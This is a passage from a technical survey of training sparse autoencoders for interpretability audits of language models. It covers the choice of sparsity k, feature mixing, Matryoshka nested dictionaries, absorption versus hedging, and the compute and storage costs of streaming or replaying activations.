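Part of the reason is duplication. A feature can occur on tokens sent to different experts, and each of those experts then needs its own latent for it. In Switch dictionaries, 5–10% of latents had a near-copy, compared with almost none in TopK dictionaries. Mudide and colleagues suspect that the duplicates are mostly frequent features, which would leave fewer latents for rare ones. An auditor would also have to recognise that two latents represent the same feature. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) reduced the duplication by sending each activation to two or more experts, but each additional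 expert reduces the compute saved.

*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that each expert still has a dense encoder. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) makes the encoder sparse. Each latent reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the activation, picked at random before training. On Qwen2.5-3B, whose activations have 2,048 coordinates, limiting each latent to seven cut the number of learned decoder values by a factor of 293 and kept 84% of the loss recovered by a full dictionary.

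A much narrower ordinary dictionary did better than an expander dictionary with the same number of learned values. The table shows the share of loss recovered at layer 12 of two models. The expander dictionaries have 16,384 latents, each limited to 30 or 102 coordinates, and the ordinary ones have 240 or 816 latents.

| Model | Expander, 30 coordinates | Ordinary, 240 latents | Expander, 102 coordinates | Ordinary, 816 latents |
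|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.894 | 0.906 | 0.919 | 0.945 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.707 | 0.767 | 0.758 | 0.873 |

A slower search for the best latents on each token nearly eliminated the gap for the smaller pair, but it processed 13,000 tokens per second instead of 1.8 million. An audit needs far more than 240 latents, so the expander might still be more useful. But a seven-coordinate latent could capture only 0.3% of the squared length of a feature spread evenly over all 2,048 coordinates, so such latents may be unable to match many of the model's own directions. Two language models also rated the coherence of latents on Pythia-70M from 1 to 5, and the seven-coordinate version scored 2.8, compared with 3.6 for an ordinary dictionary. Expander dictionaries are therefore not yet a good choice for an audit.

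### How a wrong k mixes features

TopK removes the search for a penalty, but the team still has to choose k. Researchers have usually treated L0 as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that if k is too low, training favors latents that mix several features.

Their simplest example has two features at right angles and a dictionary that can fire only one latent at a time. Suppose the features are computer code and concealment, each with strength 1. Code occurs alone on 40% of tokens, both occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the remaining 20%. The correct dictionary has a separate latent for each feature. In the alternative dictionary, the code latent's direction mixes code and concealment in a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4. The table gives the squared error of each dictionary.

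| Token contains | Share of tokens | Correct latents | Mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 40% | 0 | 0.31 |
| Code and concealment | 40% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.15 |

When both features occur, the correct dictionary has to leave one out. The mixed latent captures most of both. It introduces an error on code alone, but this error is smaller than the one from leaving out a feature, so training pushes the dictionary toward the mixed latent. An auditor would see the same latent fire on harmless code and on code that conceals something.

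The effect was just as clear in a larger artificial dataset with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With k = 11, the dictionary learned every feature correctly. With k = 5, it mixed features in every latent, yet its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary when also limited to five latents. With k = 18, some latents were mixed but many were still correct. Setting k too low therefore did more harm than setting it too high, and comparing dictionaries by reconstruction error at a fixed L0 could lead a team to reject the correct one.

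Features that rarely occur together also mix, but with the opposite sign. A latent for French poetry might include a negative component of the Harry Potter feature. Steering with that latent would push the model towards French poetry and away from Harry Potter, which may partly explain why steering with SAE latents often gives disappointing results.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove for their simplified setting that a small amount of mixing lowers the error whenever some inputs have more than k active features. Training then moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. This suggests that a team could damage a good published dictionary by fine-tuning it with a lower k.

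### Finding a suitable k

Mixing leaves a trace in the dictionary. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of the m decoder directions $w_i$:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(w_i, w_j) \rvert$$

In the artificial data, this score was lowest at the correct L0. Calculating it requires no text or labels, and would take less than a second on a GPU for a dictionary of 131,072 latents on Llama. Training dictionaries at several values of k to compare takes far more compute.

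The experiments used BatchTopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The similarity score rose sharply as k fell below about 200, and accuracy on more than 100 sparse-probing tasks also peaked at a k of about 200. Most dictionaries listed on Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100.

A k of 200 may not be right for every model. On one Gemma layer, the similarity score was nearly the same across a wide range of k, so it was enough to rule out a very low k but not to identify the best one. Some of the probing tests used 16 latents at a time, while an auditor usually reads one. The best k probably also varies between latents. At k = 750, some of Gemma's latents seemed to fire too readily while others still seemed too restricted.

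JumpReLU can adapt to this because each latent has its own threshold. It did much better than BatchTopK on Gemma when L0 was high, and on the artificial data a wide range of penalties led to roughly the correct L0. Being hard to set to a chosen L0 may therefore be partly an advantage for JumpReLU, at least with the training recipe that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso took from Anthropic.

A low-compute run at a default such as k = 32 can therefore mislead an auditor without the usual scores showing a problem. Mixing features in one latent lowers reconstruction error. Automated interpretability scores may also be misleading, because Balagansky and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK latents scored higher at k = 32 than at k = 128. If a latent labelled "computer code" also carries part of a concealment feature, the auditor may dismiss it when it fires, and removing it in an experiment will affect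 both features.

A small search for the best k is practical. In the Llama example, training five dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the same 500 million tokens at layer 16 would take about four hours. But the best k for a narrow dictionary is probably too low for a wide one. In the artificial data, the best L0 was 7.6 for a dictionary with room for half the features and 11 for one with room for all of them. The team should therefore choose a higher k than the search finds. It can also start training with a high k and lower it gradually. Dictionaries that started at 20 and moved to the correct 11 still learned the right features, while those that started at 2 never fully recovered. A higher k gives the auditor more to read, since a 1,000-token transcript produces 200,000 firings at k = 200, compared with 32,000 at k = 32.

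### One dictionary for several values of k

Another way to avoid committing to one k is to train a single dictionary that works at many. An ordinary TopK dictionary does not, because its reconstructions get worse if the user keeps many more latents than it had in training. Gao and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a second loss term for 4k latents. Balagansky and colleagues extend the idea to every number up to a maximum K. If $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from only the j strongest latents, their loss is

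$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert_2^2$$

This takes little extra compute, because the program can add the latents one at a time and record the error after each. Including only every eighth value of j worked just as well.

One such dictionary, trained on a billion tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations with 65,536 latents and K = 128, matched or beat separate TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries trained at K = 32, 64 and 128. Its automated interpretability score was almost the same at 128 latents as at 32, while the separate dictionaries scored worse at 128.

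| Training program | Time per step |
|---|---|
| TopK with the kernels of Gao and colleagues | 10.48 ms |
| TopK with a combined kernel | 9.92 ms |
| All values up to 128, with the same combined kernel | 10.05 ms |

The 4–5% speedup comes from calculating the error inside the decoder kernel, and ordinary TopK benefits from it slightly more. Replacing three runs with one saves much more time, reducing training time by about 68%.

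However, the method may not protect against mixed features. Its maximum of 128 is below the 200 or so that seemed best for Gemma. Its loss also includes terms for one latent, two latents and so on, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument implies that each term below the correct L0 rewards mixing. Good interpretability scores don't rule out mixing, since a person can often describe quite accurately when a mixed latent fires. A team that uses this method should compare its similarity score with that of an ordinary dictionary trained at k = 200.

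## Training several dictionary sizes at once with Matryoshka autoencoders

After choosing a sparsity rule and k, a team still has to choose the dictionary's width, and nobody knows the best width for a new model in advance. A narrow dictionary has no room for rare features, but a wide one can do worse on common concepts. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (2026), Vafaii, Rao and colleagues tested the published Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B on 113 sparse-probing tasks, using one latent per task. With about 20 active latents per token, accuracy fell from 73.4% at 16,384 latents to 70.3% at a million. With about 200, it rose from 76.8% to 77.9%. Extra width therefore seems to hurt mainly when few latents are active per token.

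The usual solution is to train several widths and compare them. In the Llama example, training dictionaries of 16,384, 32,768, 65,536 and 131,072 latents at layer 16 takes about 12 GFLOP per token, compared with 6.4 GFLOP for the widest alone. The three smaller dictionaries together take less compute than the largest, so not training them saves less than half of the total.

### A loss for every prefix

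A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest might be the first 2,048 latents, the next the first 6,144, and so on up to the full width. Each of these prefixes has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents. Noa Nabeshima and a group around Bart Bussmann published the idea separately in December 2024, and then wrote a joint paper. Their loss is

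$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of prefix sizes, $d_j$ is the direction of latent j, and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The last term, with weight α, is the auxiliary loss that revives dead latents. The program encodes each activation once and applies BatchTopK to the whole dictionary. It then adds the latents' contributions one group at a time and records the error after each group.

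With prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents, the first 2,048 latents affect all five reconstruction errors and the last 34,816 affect only one. Training therefore tends to put widely useful latents first and specific ones last.

### Why the general latent keeps firing

Suppose tokens about dogs have an activation of (1, 1) and tokens about other animals have an activation of (1, 0). A dictionary with two latents can reconstruct both perfectly in two ways. In the first, an "animal" latent fires on all animals, and a "dog" latent adds the second component for dogs. In the second, called feature absorption, the "animal" latent doesn't fire on dogs, and the "dog" latent represents both components. The table compares the two dictionaries on a dog token.

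| | "Animal" fires on dogs | "Animal" is silent on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "dog" latent | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Squared error, both latents | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error, first latent alone | 1 | 2 |

An ordinary autoencoder's loss doesn't include the last row, so absorption leaves its error unchanged while using one fewer active latent. If the first latent is also a Matryoshka prefix, absorption adds 1 to the loss on every dog token. Absorption then lowers the total loss only if the active latent it frees reduces the loss elsewhere by more than 1.

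This protection works only if the general latent is in an earlier prefix than the specific one. If they are in the same group, every reconstruction includes both latents or neither, and training favors absorption as much as before.

### Results on Gemma-2-2B

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) first examines a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate latent did so instead. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had both latents for specific names and a general latent that still fired on those names.

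They then trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using the five prefixes listed above. These are the results with 40 active latents per token:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed to detect a word's first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The drop in absorption is very large for a decrease of two percentage points in explained variance. At higher L0, the two designs added about the same amount to the language model's loss. Matryoshka latents overlapped less with one another than BatchTopK latents did, and their written explanations predicted firing about as well.

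Matryoshka dictionaries also did better than BatchTopK on sparse probing at every sparsity level. They did considerably better than six other designs on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, the two concept-erasure tests that Chanin later found unreliable.

The probing advantage may depend on a low L0. Vafaii and colleagues trained both designs on 50 million tokens from the same layer, with five random seeds each, and chose the best L0 for each, mostly between 200 and 800. Single-latent probing accuracy differed by at most 0.2 percentage points at any width from 16,384 to 524,288. On RAVEL, the test of changing one fact at a time, BatchTopK was slightly ahead at three of the four widths.

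A higher k may therefore provide some of the same benefit, because absorption reduces the number of active latents needed, which helps less when more are available. But neither of these tests measures absorption directly. Absorption is still a concern for auditors, because a "concealment" latent that doesn't activate on one unusual kind of concealment could miss the case that matters.

### How long training takes

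Matryoshka training adds little time to decoding because it computes each latent's contribution only once. The extra time goes into calculating an error for each prefix and combining the resulting updates. Bussmann and colleagues report that training takes about 50% longer with five prefixes.

Vafaii and colleagues measured a smaller overhead on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. Their Matryoshka dictionaries had prefixes of 4,096 and 16,384 latents plus the full width. The table gives the seconds needed to train on 999,424 tokens, with the activations already in GPU memory. The fourth column shows the estimated time for separate BatchTopK runs at the same sizes, assuming that training 4,096 latents takes a quarter as long as training 16,384.

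| Width | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Separate runs | Mean-field | BeFOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 33 |
| 65,536 | 9.2 | 10.7 | 12.6 | 10.2 | 119 |
| 131,072 | 17.9 | 20.1 | 21.3 | 19.9 | 235 |
| 524,288 | 70.1 | 77.4 | 73.5 | 78.3 | 989 |

Matryoshka training took 10–17% longer than BatchTopK. Compared with training each dictionary size separately, it would take 15% less time at a width of 65,536 and 6% less at 131,072. At 524,288 it would take 5% longer, because training the two small dictionaries separately takes less time than the Matryoshka overhead. Each timing comes from a single run, so differences of a few percent may not be reliable.

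Matryoshka training saves more compute when the widths are closer together. For the four Llama widths, separate runs that share activations take about 19 GFLOP per token, including the language model. One Matryoshka run would take about 14 GFLOP with a 12% overhead, saving 26%, or 17 GFLOP with a 50% overhead, saving 13%. Compared with rerunning the language model for every width, the run with a 12% overhead saves 65%, but most of that comes from sharing activations.

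The saving on scoring labels is better. The four Llama dictionaries have 245,760 latents in total, and scoring their labels by fuzzing would cost about $1,660 at the 2024 price, compared with $890 for one dictionary of 131,072 latents.

The last two columns show methods that find each token's active latents in repeated steps instead of with a trained encoder. BeFOND, the paper's new method, lets overlapping latents suppress one another at each step. At 524,288 latents it had the best scores, including a single-latent probing accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 77.4% for Matryoshka. After about 6 million tokens, it also matched the probing score of the Gemma Scope dictionary, which had trained on 8 billion.

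BeFOND accounts for only some of this apparent thousandfold saving, since the ordinary BatchTopK dictionary reached essentially the same score with 50 million tokens. At the measured speeds, training BatchTopK on those tokens takes 58 minutes, while training BeFOND on 6 million takes 99 minutes. BeFOND is more attractive when generating activations takes a lot of compute, because it needs about an eighth as much text to reach that score.

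### Cutting down an ordinary dictionary

A team can also train one wide dictionary in the usual way and discard latents afterwards. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, sort the latents from highest to lowest average squared activation on a sample of text and keep the first G. Sorting does not affect the reconstruction in the dictionaries they used.

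Pruning works because a few latents account for most of the total squared firing strength. In TopK dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the average squared firing strength of the latent ranked $r$ roughly followed a power law, $1/r^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 1.03 and 1.27. If the exponent were 1.1, the bottom three-quarters of a 65,536-latent dictionary would account for about 7% of the total. The true share is probably smaller, because the values fell faster than a power law among the lowest-ranked latents.

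Peter and Søgaard compared pruned dictionaries with Matryoshka ones on an early layer of Gemma-2-2B. Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed activations better at every size below the full width. But a language model using written explanations of the latents predicted the firing of ordinary latents more accurately than that of Matryoshka latents. Within the Matryoshka dictionary, the correlation between predicted and actual firing was 0.74 in the innermost prefix and 0.57 in the outermost. Bussmann and colleagues, who trained on ten times as many tokens, found no such disadvantage.

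Keeping only the first 16,384 or 32,768 latents of a larger dictionary worked about as well as training a dictionary of that size from scratch. Cutting too many latents gave worse results, and a 65,536-latent dictionary cut to 16,384 did worse than a 32,768-latent one cut to the same size, probably because wide dictionaries split one general concept among several latents. Bussmann and colleagues found that separately trained dictionaries explained more of the variance than Matryoshka prefixes of the same size, so the two methods may not perform equally well in longer runs.

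Pruning saves the most training compute of the three options, because it requires training only the largest dictionary. For widths of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536, this takes 43% less compute than training all three separately. A Matryoshka run saves only 29%, because each step took about 25% longer in these experiments. The main reason to choose Matryoshka training is therefore its lower absorption.

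### Narrow prefixes merge related features

The strongest objection to Matryoshka training is that its smallest prefixes may have too few latents to keep correlated features separate. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that dictionaries with too few latents mix such features, much as they do when k is too low.

In the animal example, suppose one animal token in five is about a dog, and the first latent alone has to reconstruct every animal token. If its direction is exactly (1, 0), its average squared error is 0.20. Tilting it 13 degrees towards "dog" lowers the error to 0.15, because the improvement on dog tokens outweighs the new error on other animal tokens. The "animal" latent then contains about a quarter as much "dog" as "animal". Chanin and colleagues found the same proportion when they trained a one-latent dictionary on data with these frequencies. *HiPACE*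 (2026), a study of absorption, similarly notes that a one-latent prefix learns the pure general direction only under extra assumptions.

Hedging and absorption call for opposite changes in width:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure to use few latents | Pressure to reconstruct well with too few latents |
| Which features it affects | A general feature and a special case of it | Any correlated features |
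| Effect on the general latent | It goes silent on special cases | It picks up part of other features |
| When it gets worse | In wider dictionaries | In narrower dictionaries |

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training it, alongside an unchanged copy. If old latents had been carrying parts of the new features, their directions should shift along the new latents' directions. The shift was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536. In one test, a single added latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most had fired on the HTML attribute "rel", which such links contain.

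Many Matryoshka prefixes are narrow enough to have this problem. The smallest had 2,048 latents in the main Gemma experiment and 4,096 in the timing tests.

The proposed remedy is to give the smaller prefixes less weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Hedging makes the general latent respond more strongly to a special case, and absorption makes it respond less, so the right weights can make the two errors cancel. Chanin and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B with prefixes from 128 to 32,768 latents and ten random seeds per setting. Weights of about 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, from the smallest prefix to the largest, gave better sparse probing results than equal weights or an ordinary dictionary, and absorption stayed low.

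Giving the smallest prefixes too little weight in the loss brings absorption back. When Bussmann and colleagues weighted each prefix in proportion to the number of latents it adds, absorption got worse.

No single set of weights suits every feature. In an artificial dataset, one general feature had three special cases that occurred with it 2%, 20% and 50% of the time. At the best weight, the general latent still contained some of the most common case and fired too weakly on the rarest. This is unfortunate for an audit because the remaining absorption affects the rare case.

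### Matryoshka dictionaries in released suites

A team may be able to use existing Matryoshka autoencoders instead of training its own. Google DeepMind used a version of the Matryoshka loss for the autoencoders in Gemma Scope 2. Participants in the MATS research programme used leftover compute to train Matryoshka dictionaries for the residual stream at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-1B. As they explain in *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, they chose narrow inner prefixes to make the most frequent features easier to study, but this probably also increases hedging. They did not tune the settings much.

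At the four layers of each model that got the full range of widths, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind still trained a separate residual-stream dictionary for each width instead of using one nested dictionary to cover them all. The three widths below a million latents account for only a quarter of the training compute at those layers.

They used prefixes to start training dictionaries that span several layers. Combining the first latents from each layer's dictionary produced many duplicates, because neighbouring layers represent similar concepts. To avoid this, they chose latents layer by layer, from first to last, and excluded each chosen latent's closest matches in later layers.

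Matryoshka training does not guarantee that a latent for a concept fires whenever the concept appears. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) examined Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with prompts such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding "yellow" could turn off many of the latents that fired on "shovel", rather than just adding some for "yellow", and the change in active latents did not match how people judge the change in meaning. This is not necessarily an error in the dictionary, because the model itself may represent a yellow shovel differently. But an auditor should test a latent on several phrasings before treating its inactivity as evidence that the concept is absent.

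Teams that train their own Matryoshka autoencoders should also change the auxiliary loss. The usual version trains dead latents to reduce the full dictionary's error, but a dead latent in an early prefix should be trained to reduce that prefix's error, which is much larger. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculated a separate auxiliary loss for each prefix and got better results, especially at low L0.

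### What an auditor loses by using only a prefix

The first part of a Matryoshka dictionary covers most of what happens on an ordinary token. Bussmann and colleagues counted the active latents in each prefix of a dictionary with 36,864:

| Latents kept | Active latents per token |
|---|---|
| 2,304 | 22 |
| 4,608 | 25 |
| 9,216 | 27 |
| 18,432 | 29 |
| 36,864 | 32 |

The first 6% of the latents produce 69% of the firings. Each of them fires about once every 105 tokens on average, while each latent in the second half of the dictionary fires about once every 6,100. A latent for a feature that occurs once in a million tokens would most likely be in the second half, if the dictionary has one.

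A prefix is safe to use for an overview of a transcript's subjects or for finding broad differences between two versions of a model. It is also a sensible first batch to label, since scoring 16,384 labels by fuzzing costs about $110. An auditor can follow up when a general latent fires unexpectedly, but latents outside the prefix may fire unexpectedly even when none inside it do.

Cutting the dictionary also saves little compute during an audit. For Llama at layer 16, going from 131,072 latents to 16,384 reduces encoding from 1.1 GFLOP per token to 0.1, but running the model up to that layer takes 7 GFLOP either way. The auditor may as well encode with the full dictionary and read the general latents first.

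A team that uses a prefix alone should cut it at one of the sizes used in training, because the latents within a group have no reliable order. It should also keep the original firing threshold. Reapplying TopK to the remaining latents would replace the discarded latents' firings with weaker ones, and the old labels might not fit these weaker firings.

Pruning an ordinary dictionary is riskier for rare features, because the sorting rule puts them last. A latent that fires with strength 10 once in a million tokens has an average squared strength of 0.0001. One that fires with strength 1 once in a hundred tokens averages 0.01, a hundred times as much. A team that has to prune could rank latents by their strongest firing on audit transcripts instead of their average on web text, and store the discarded ones so it can restore them later.

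Even the full dictionary may represent rare features badly. Vafaii and colleagues show that, under ordinary gradient descent, the average update to an isolated latent's direction is proportional to how often its feature occurs. A feature that is a thousand times rarer therefore takes about a thousand times as many tokens to learn equally well. Adam, the optimiser most teams use, only partly closes this gap. The outermost latents are therefore likely to be the least trained when a short run ends, and adding more of them cannot make up for training on too little text.

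## Storing, streaming and replaying activations

Training on more text helps with rare latents, but it requires generating more activations and storing them until the dictionary has trained on them. A team can save every activation to disk and train from there. It can also stream activations, generating them during training and holding them briefly in memory before discarding them. A third option is to save a smaller set and replay it, training on the same activations many times.

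### How a streaming buffer works

A language model reads one passage at a time, so its activations come out in the order of the text. Streaming programs mix them in a memory buffer before training on them. In SAELens, an open-source training library, the buffer works like this:

1. The program runs the language model on passages until the buffer is full.
2. It shuffles everything in the buffer.
3. It sends half of the activations to the dictionary in batches and keeps the other half.
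4. It refills the empty half with activations from new passages, then shuffles again.

Without shuffling, a batch of 4,096 activations would come from just four passages of 1,024 tokens. If one were a recipe, a quarter of the batch would push the dictionary towards describing recipes, and the next batch would push it towards something else. According to SAELens, such correlated batches can hurt training. They should be especially bad for BatchTopK, because all the tokens in a batch share a fixed total of active latents.

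With a buffer of 100,000 activations, about half of the recipe's tokens leave in the first round, spread over 12 batches. Each batch gets about 42 of them, or 1% of the batch. The rest leave in later rounds, mixed with tokens from newer passages. For Llama-3.1 8B, this buffer takes only 0.8 gigabytes of memory.

Published examples use very different buffer sizes. The sample settings in SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* give a buffer of about 262,000 activations from 1,024 short passages. An example in *Train Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to OpenMOSS's open-source library, uses 16,384 activations from only 16 passages of 1,024 tokens each. A team that copies an example with a buffer this small could enlarge it using almost no extra resources.

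### Sharing one stream

Streaming needs almost no disk space, but the language model has to process the text again for every new training run. EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* describes a library that only streams, which lets it handle very large models and datasets but makes it slower to try different settings.

Regenerating activations for each dictionary can take most of the training time. OpenMOSS gives the example of training a dictionary of 6,144 latents on Pythia-160M activations from 800 million tokens. This takes about six hours with streaming, or 30 minutes if the activations are already on disk, where they take up 1.2 terabytes. The 30 minutes do not include generating the activations. If that takes the other five and a half hours, storage doesn't reduce the total time for the first dictionary, but training ten dictionaries one after another would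 take about 10.5 hours with storage and 60 with streaming.

If the language model stops at the layer being studied, it should account for only about two-thirds of the operations in this example. But it seems to account for over 90% of the time, so it probably uses the GPU less efficiently than the dictionary does. If the same is true of Llama, the estimates in earlier sections understate how much time streaming takes.

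Training several dictionaries on one stream avoids most of the repetition. EleutherAI's library does this for dictionaries at different layers. One of its sample commands trains a dictionary at every second layer of Llama 3 8B on eight GPUs, with at most 48 gigabytes of memory on each.

Memory limits how many dictionaries can train on the same stream of activations. With 32-bit numbers and the Adam optimiser, a weight and its gradient take four bytes each and Adam's running averages take eight, so each parameter takes about 16 bytes during training. A Llama dictionary of 16,384 latents takes 2 gigabytes, and one of 131,072 takes 17 gigabytes. A GPU with 80 gigabytes that also holds the language model has room for about two dozen of the smaller dictionaries or three of the larger ones.

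The other drawback is that the team has to choose all the settings before it starts. If the results show that k should have been higher, the team has to generate all the activations again. This may not matter for narrow dictionaries on a small model. *Adam Karvonen's Shortform* reports that training six dictionaries of about 16,000 latents on 200 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B took about six hours on a consumer GPU and cost about $1.20.

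### Storing every activation

Once all the activations are on disk, a team can change the training settings and retrain without running the language model again. SAELens and OpenMOSS both support this, and both come with warnings about the disk space it needs. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes) to store activations for 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, using four bytes per number. OpenMOSS's example halves the space by using two bytes per number, but still trains the dictionary in 32-bit precision.

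The disks also have to be fast. Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than 1 gibibyte per second to keep up with training a single dictionary. They set up servers that read each batch from disk once and passed it to several jobs training dictionaries with different settings. In the Llama example, the GPU could train a dictionary of 16,384 latents on about 500,000 activations per second, which requires reading 4 gigabytes per second. A wider dictionary needs less bandwidth because each activation takes longer to process.

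Activations can be stored even for the largest open models, but not on a small budget. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes saving activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. The activations for three billion tokens took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Goodfire modified software built for serving models to many users, and each eight-GPU machine then processed 14,000 tokens per second. At that rate, ten machines would finish in six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler program on the same hardware would take nearly a week, so the choice of software can matter as much as any technique for saving activations.

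### How many unique activations a dictionary needs

In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested whether a dictionary needs a fresh activation at every step. They trained BatchTopK dictionaries with k = 32 on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, using web text. Their 96 runs covered every combination of four widths (about 16,000 to 128,000 latents), three training budgets (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats) and eight buffer sizes. The largest buffer held the full budget, with no replay, and the smallest held 1/128 of it, replayed 128 times.

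Very small buffers did badly. With a budget of 128 million, a dictionary of 32,000 latents explained 58.7% of the variance when it trained on one million activations 128 times, and 66.1% when every activation was new. But the benefit of more unique activations soon levelled off. Koriagin and colleagues recommend the smallest buffer whose explained variance comes within 0.005 of the best result for the same width and budget. These are their recommendations for the largest budget:

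| Width | Best explained variance | Unique activations | Passes | Disk space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 65.3% | 20 million | 64 | 153 GiB |
| 32,000 | 68.1% | 40 million | 32 | 305 GiB |
| 64,000 | 70.3% | 80 million | 16 | 610 GiB |
| 128,000 | 72.0% | 160 million | 8 | 1.19 TiB |

A Llama activation takes 8 KiB at two bytes per number. Storing all 1.28 billion activations would take 9.54 TiB, compared with 152.6 GiB for 20 million. Across the twelve combinations of width and budget, the recommended buffers reduce storage by a factor of 8 to 64.

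Each row of the table has about 1,200 unique activations per latent, which is a useful starting point for other widths but may be too low for wide dictionaries with long training runs. For the three narrower widths, the recommended buffer was the same at training budgets of 640 million and 1.28 billion. For the widest, it doubled from 80 million to 160 million, and it might grow further with a budget of 8 billion. All the main runs also used k = 32, well below the 200 or so that seemed best for Gemma.

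### Discounting repeated activations

Koriagin and colleagues summarise the results with a formula that converts replayed activations into an equivalent number of fresh ones. They adapted it from research on training language models on limited text. If U is the number of unique activations and N is the training budget, each activation repeats R = N/U − 1 times after its first use, and the effective count is

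$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

The constant R* controls how quickly repeats lose their value. If R is much smaller than R*, a repeat is worth almost as much as a new activation. If R is much larger, further repeats add almost nothing, and the effective count levels off at U(1 + R*). The fitted values are

$$R^* = 103.3\,D^{-0.526}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 0.760 - 0.328\,D^{-0.486} - 0.440\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}$$

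These coefficients reproduce the published results when D is the width in thousands of latents and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is in millions. The second term is the loss from having too few latents, and the third is the loss from having too little data.

For a width of 16,000, R* is about 24. Training on 20 million activations for 64 passes (R = 63) uses 1.28 billion examples, which are worth about 465 million fresh ones, or a little over a third as many. For a width of 128,000, R* is only 8, so each repeat helps less with wider dictionaries.

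In this example, the formula predicts that replay lowers explained variance by 0.009, but the measured drop was less than 0.005. A team following the formula would therefore have stored 40 million activations instead of 20 million. The formula gave a buffer one size too large in six of the twelve combinations and matched the measurements in the other six. Its typical error is 0.0048, about as large as the tolerance, so it is better for a first estimate than for a final choice.

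### Other layers, models and kinds of text

The same levelling-off appeared at layers 5 and 25 of Llama, and in the middle of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The levelling-off did not depend on the sparsity rule. With 32,000 latents and a budget of 640 million activations, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries all needed 40 million unique ones.

Python code also needed 40 million, but mathematical text needed 80 million, though it missed the tolerance at 40 million by only 0.0015. The choice of tolerance matters as much as the type of text. Halving the tolerance to 0.0025 doubles the recommended buffer for three of the four widths at that budget, and doubling it to 0.01 halves the buffer for three of the four.

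These checks support the general pattern better than they support the exact coefficients. Koriagin and colleagues had to refit part of the formula for each new layer and model, and they tested only one width there. They also trained each dictionary with only one random seed, so it is unclear how much of a 0.005 difference is due to chance.

### What replay saves in compute

Replay also reduces the work of generating activations. Storing the full set saves nothing on the first dictionary, because the language model still has to read every token once. With replay, it reads only the tokens in the buffer. If generating an activation takes $C_{\text{gen}}$ and training on it takes $C_{\text{SAE}}$, streaming takes this many times as much compute as replay:

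$$\frac{N\,(C_{\text{gen}} + C_{\text{SAE}})}{U\,C_{\text{gen}} + N\,C_{\text{SAE}}}$$

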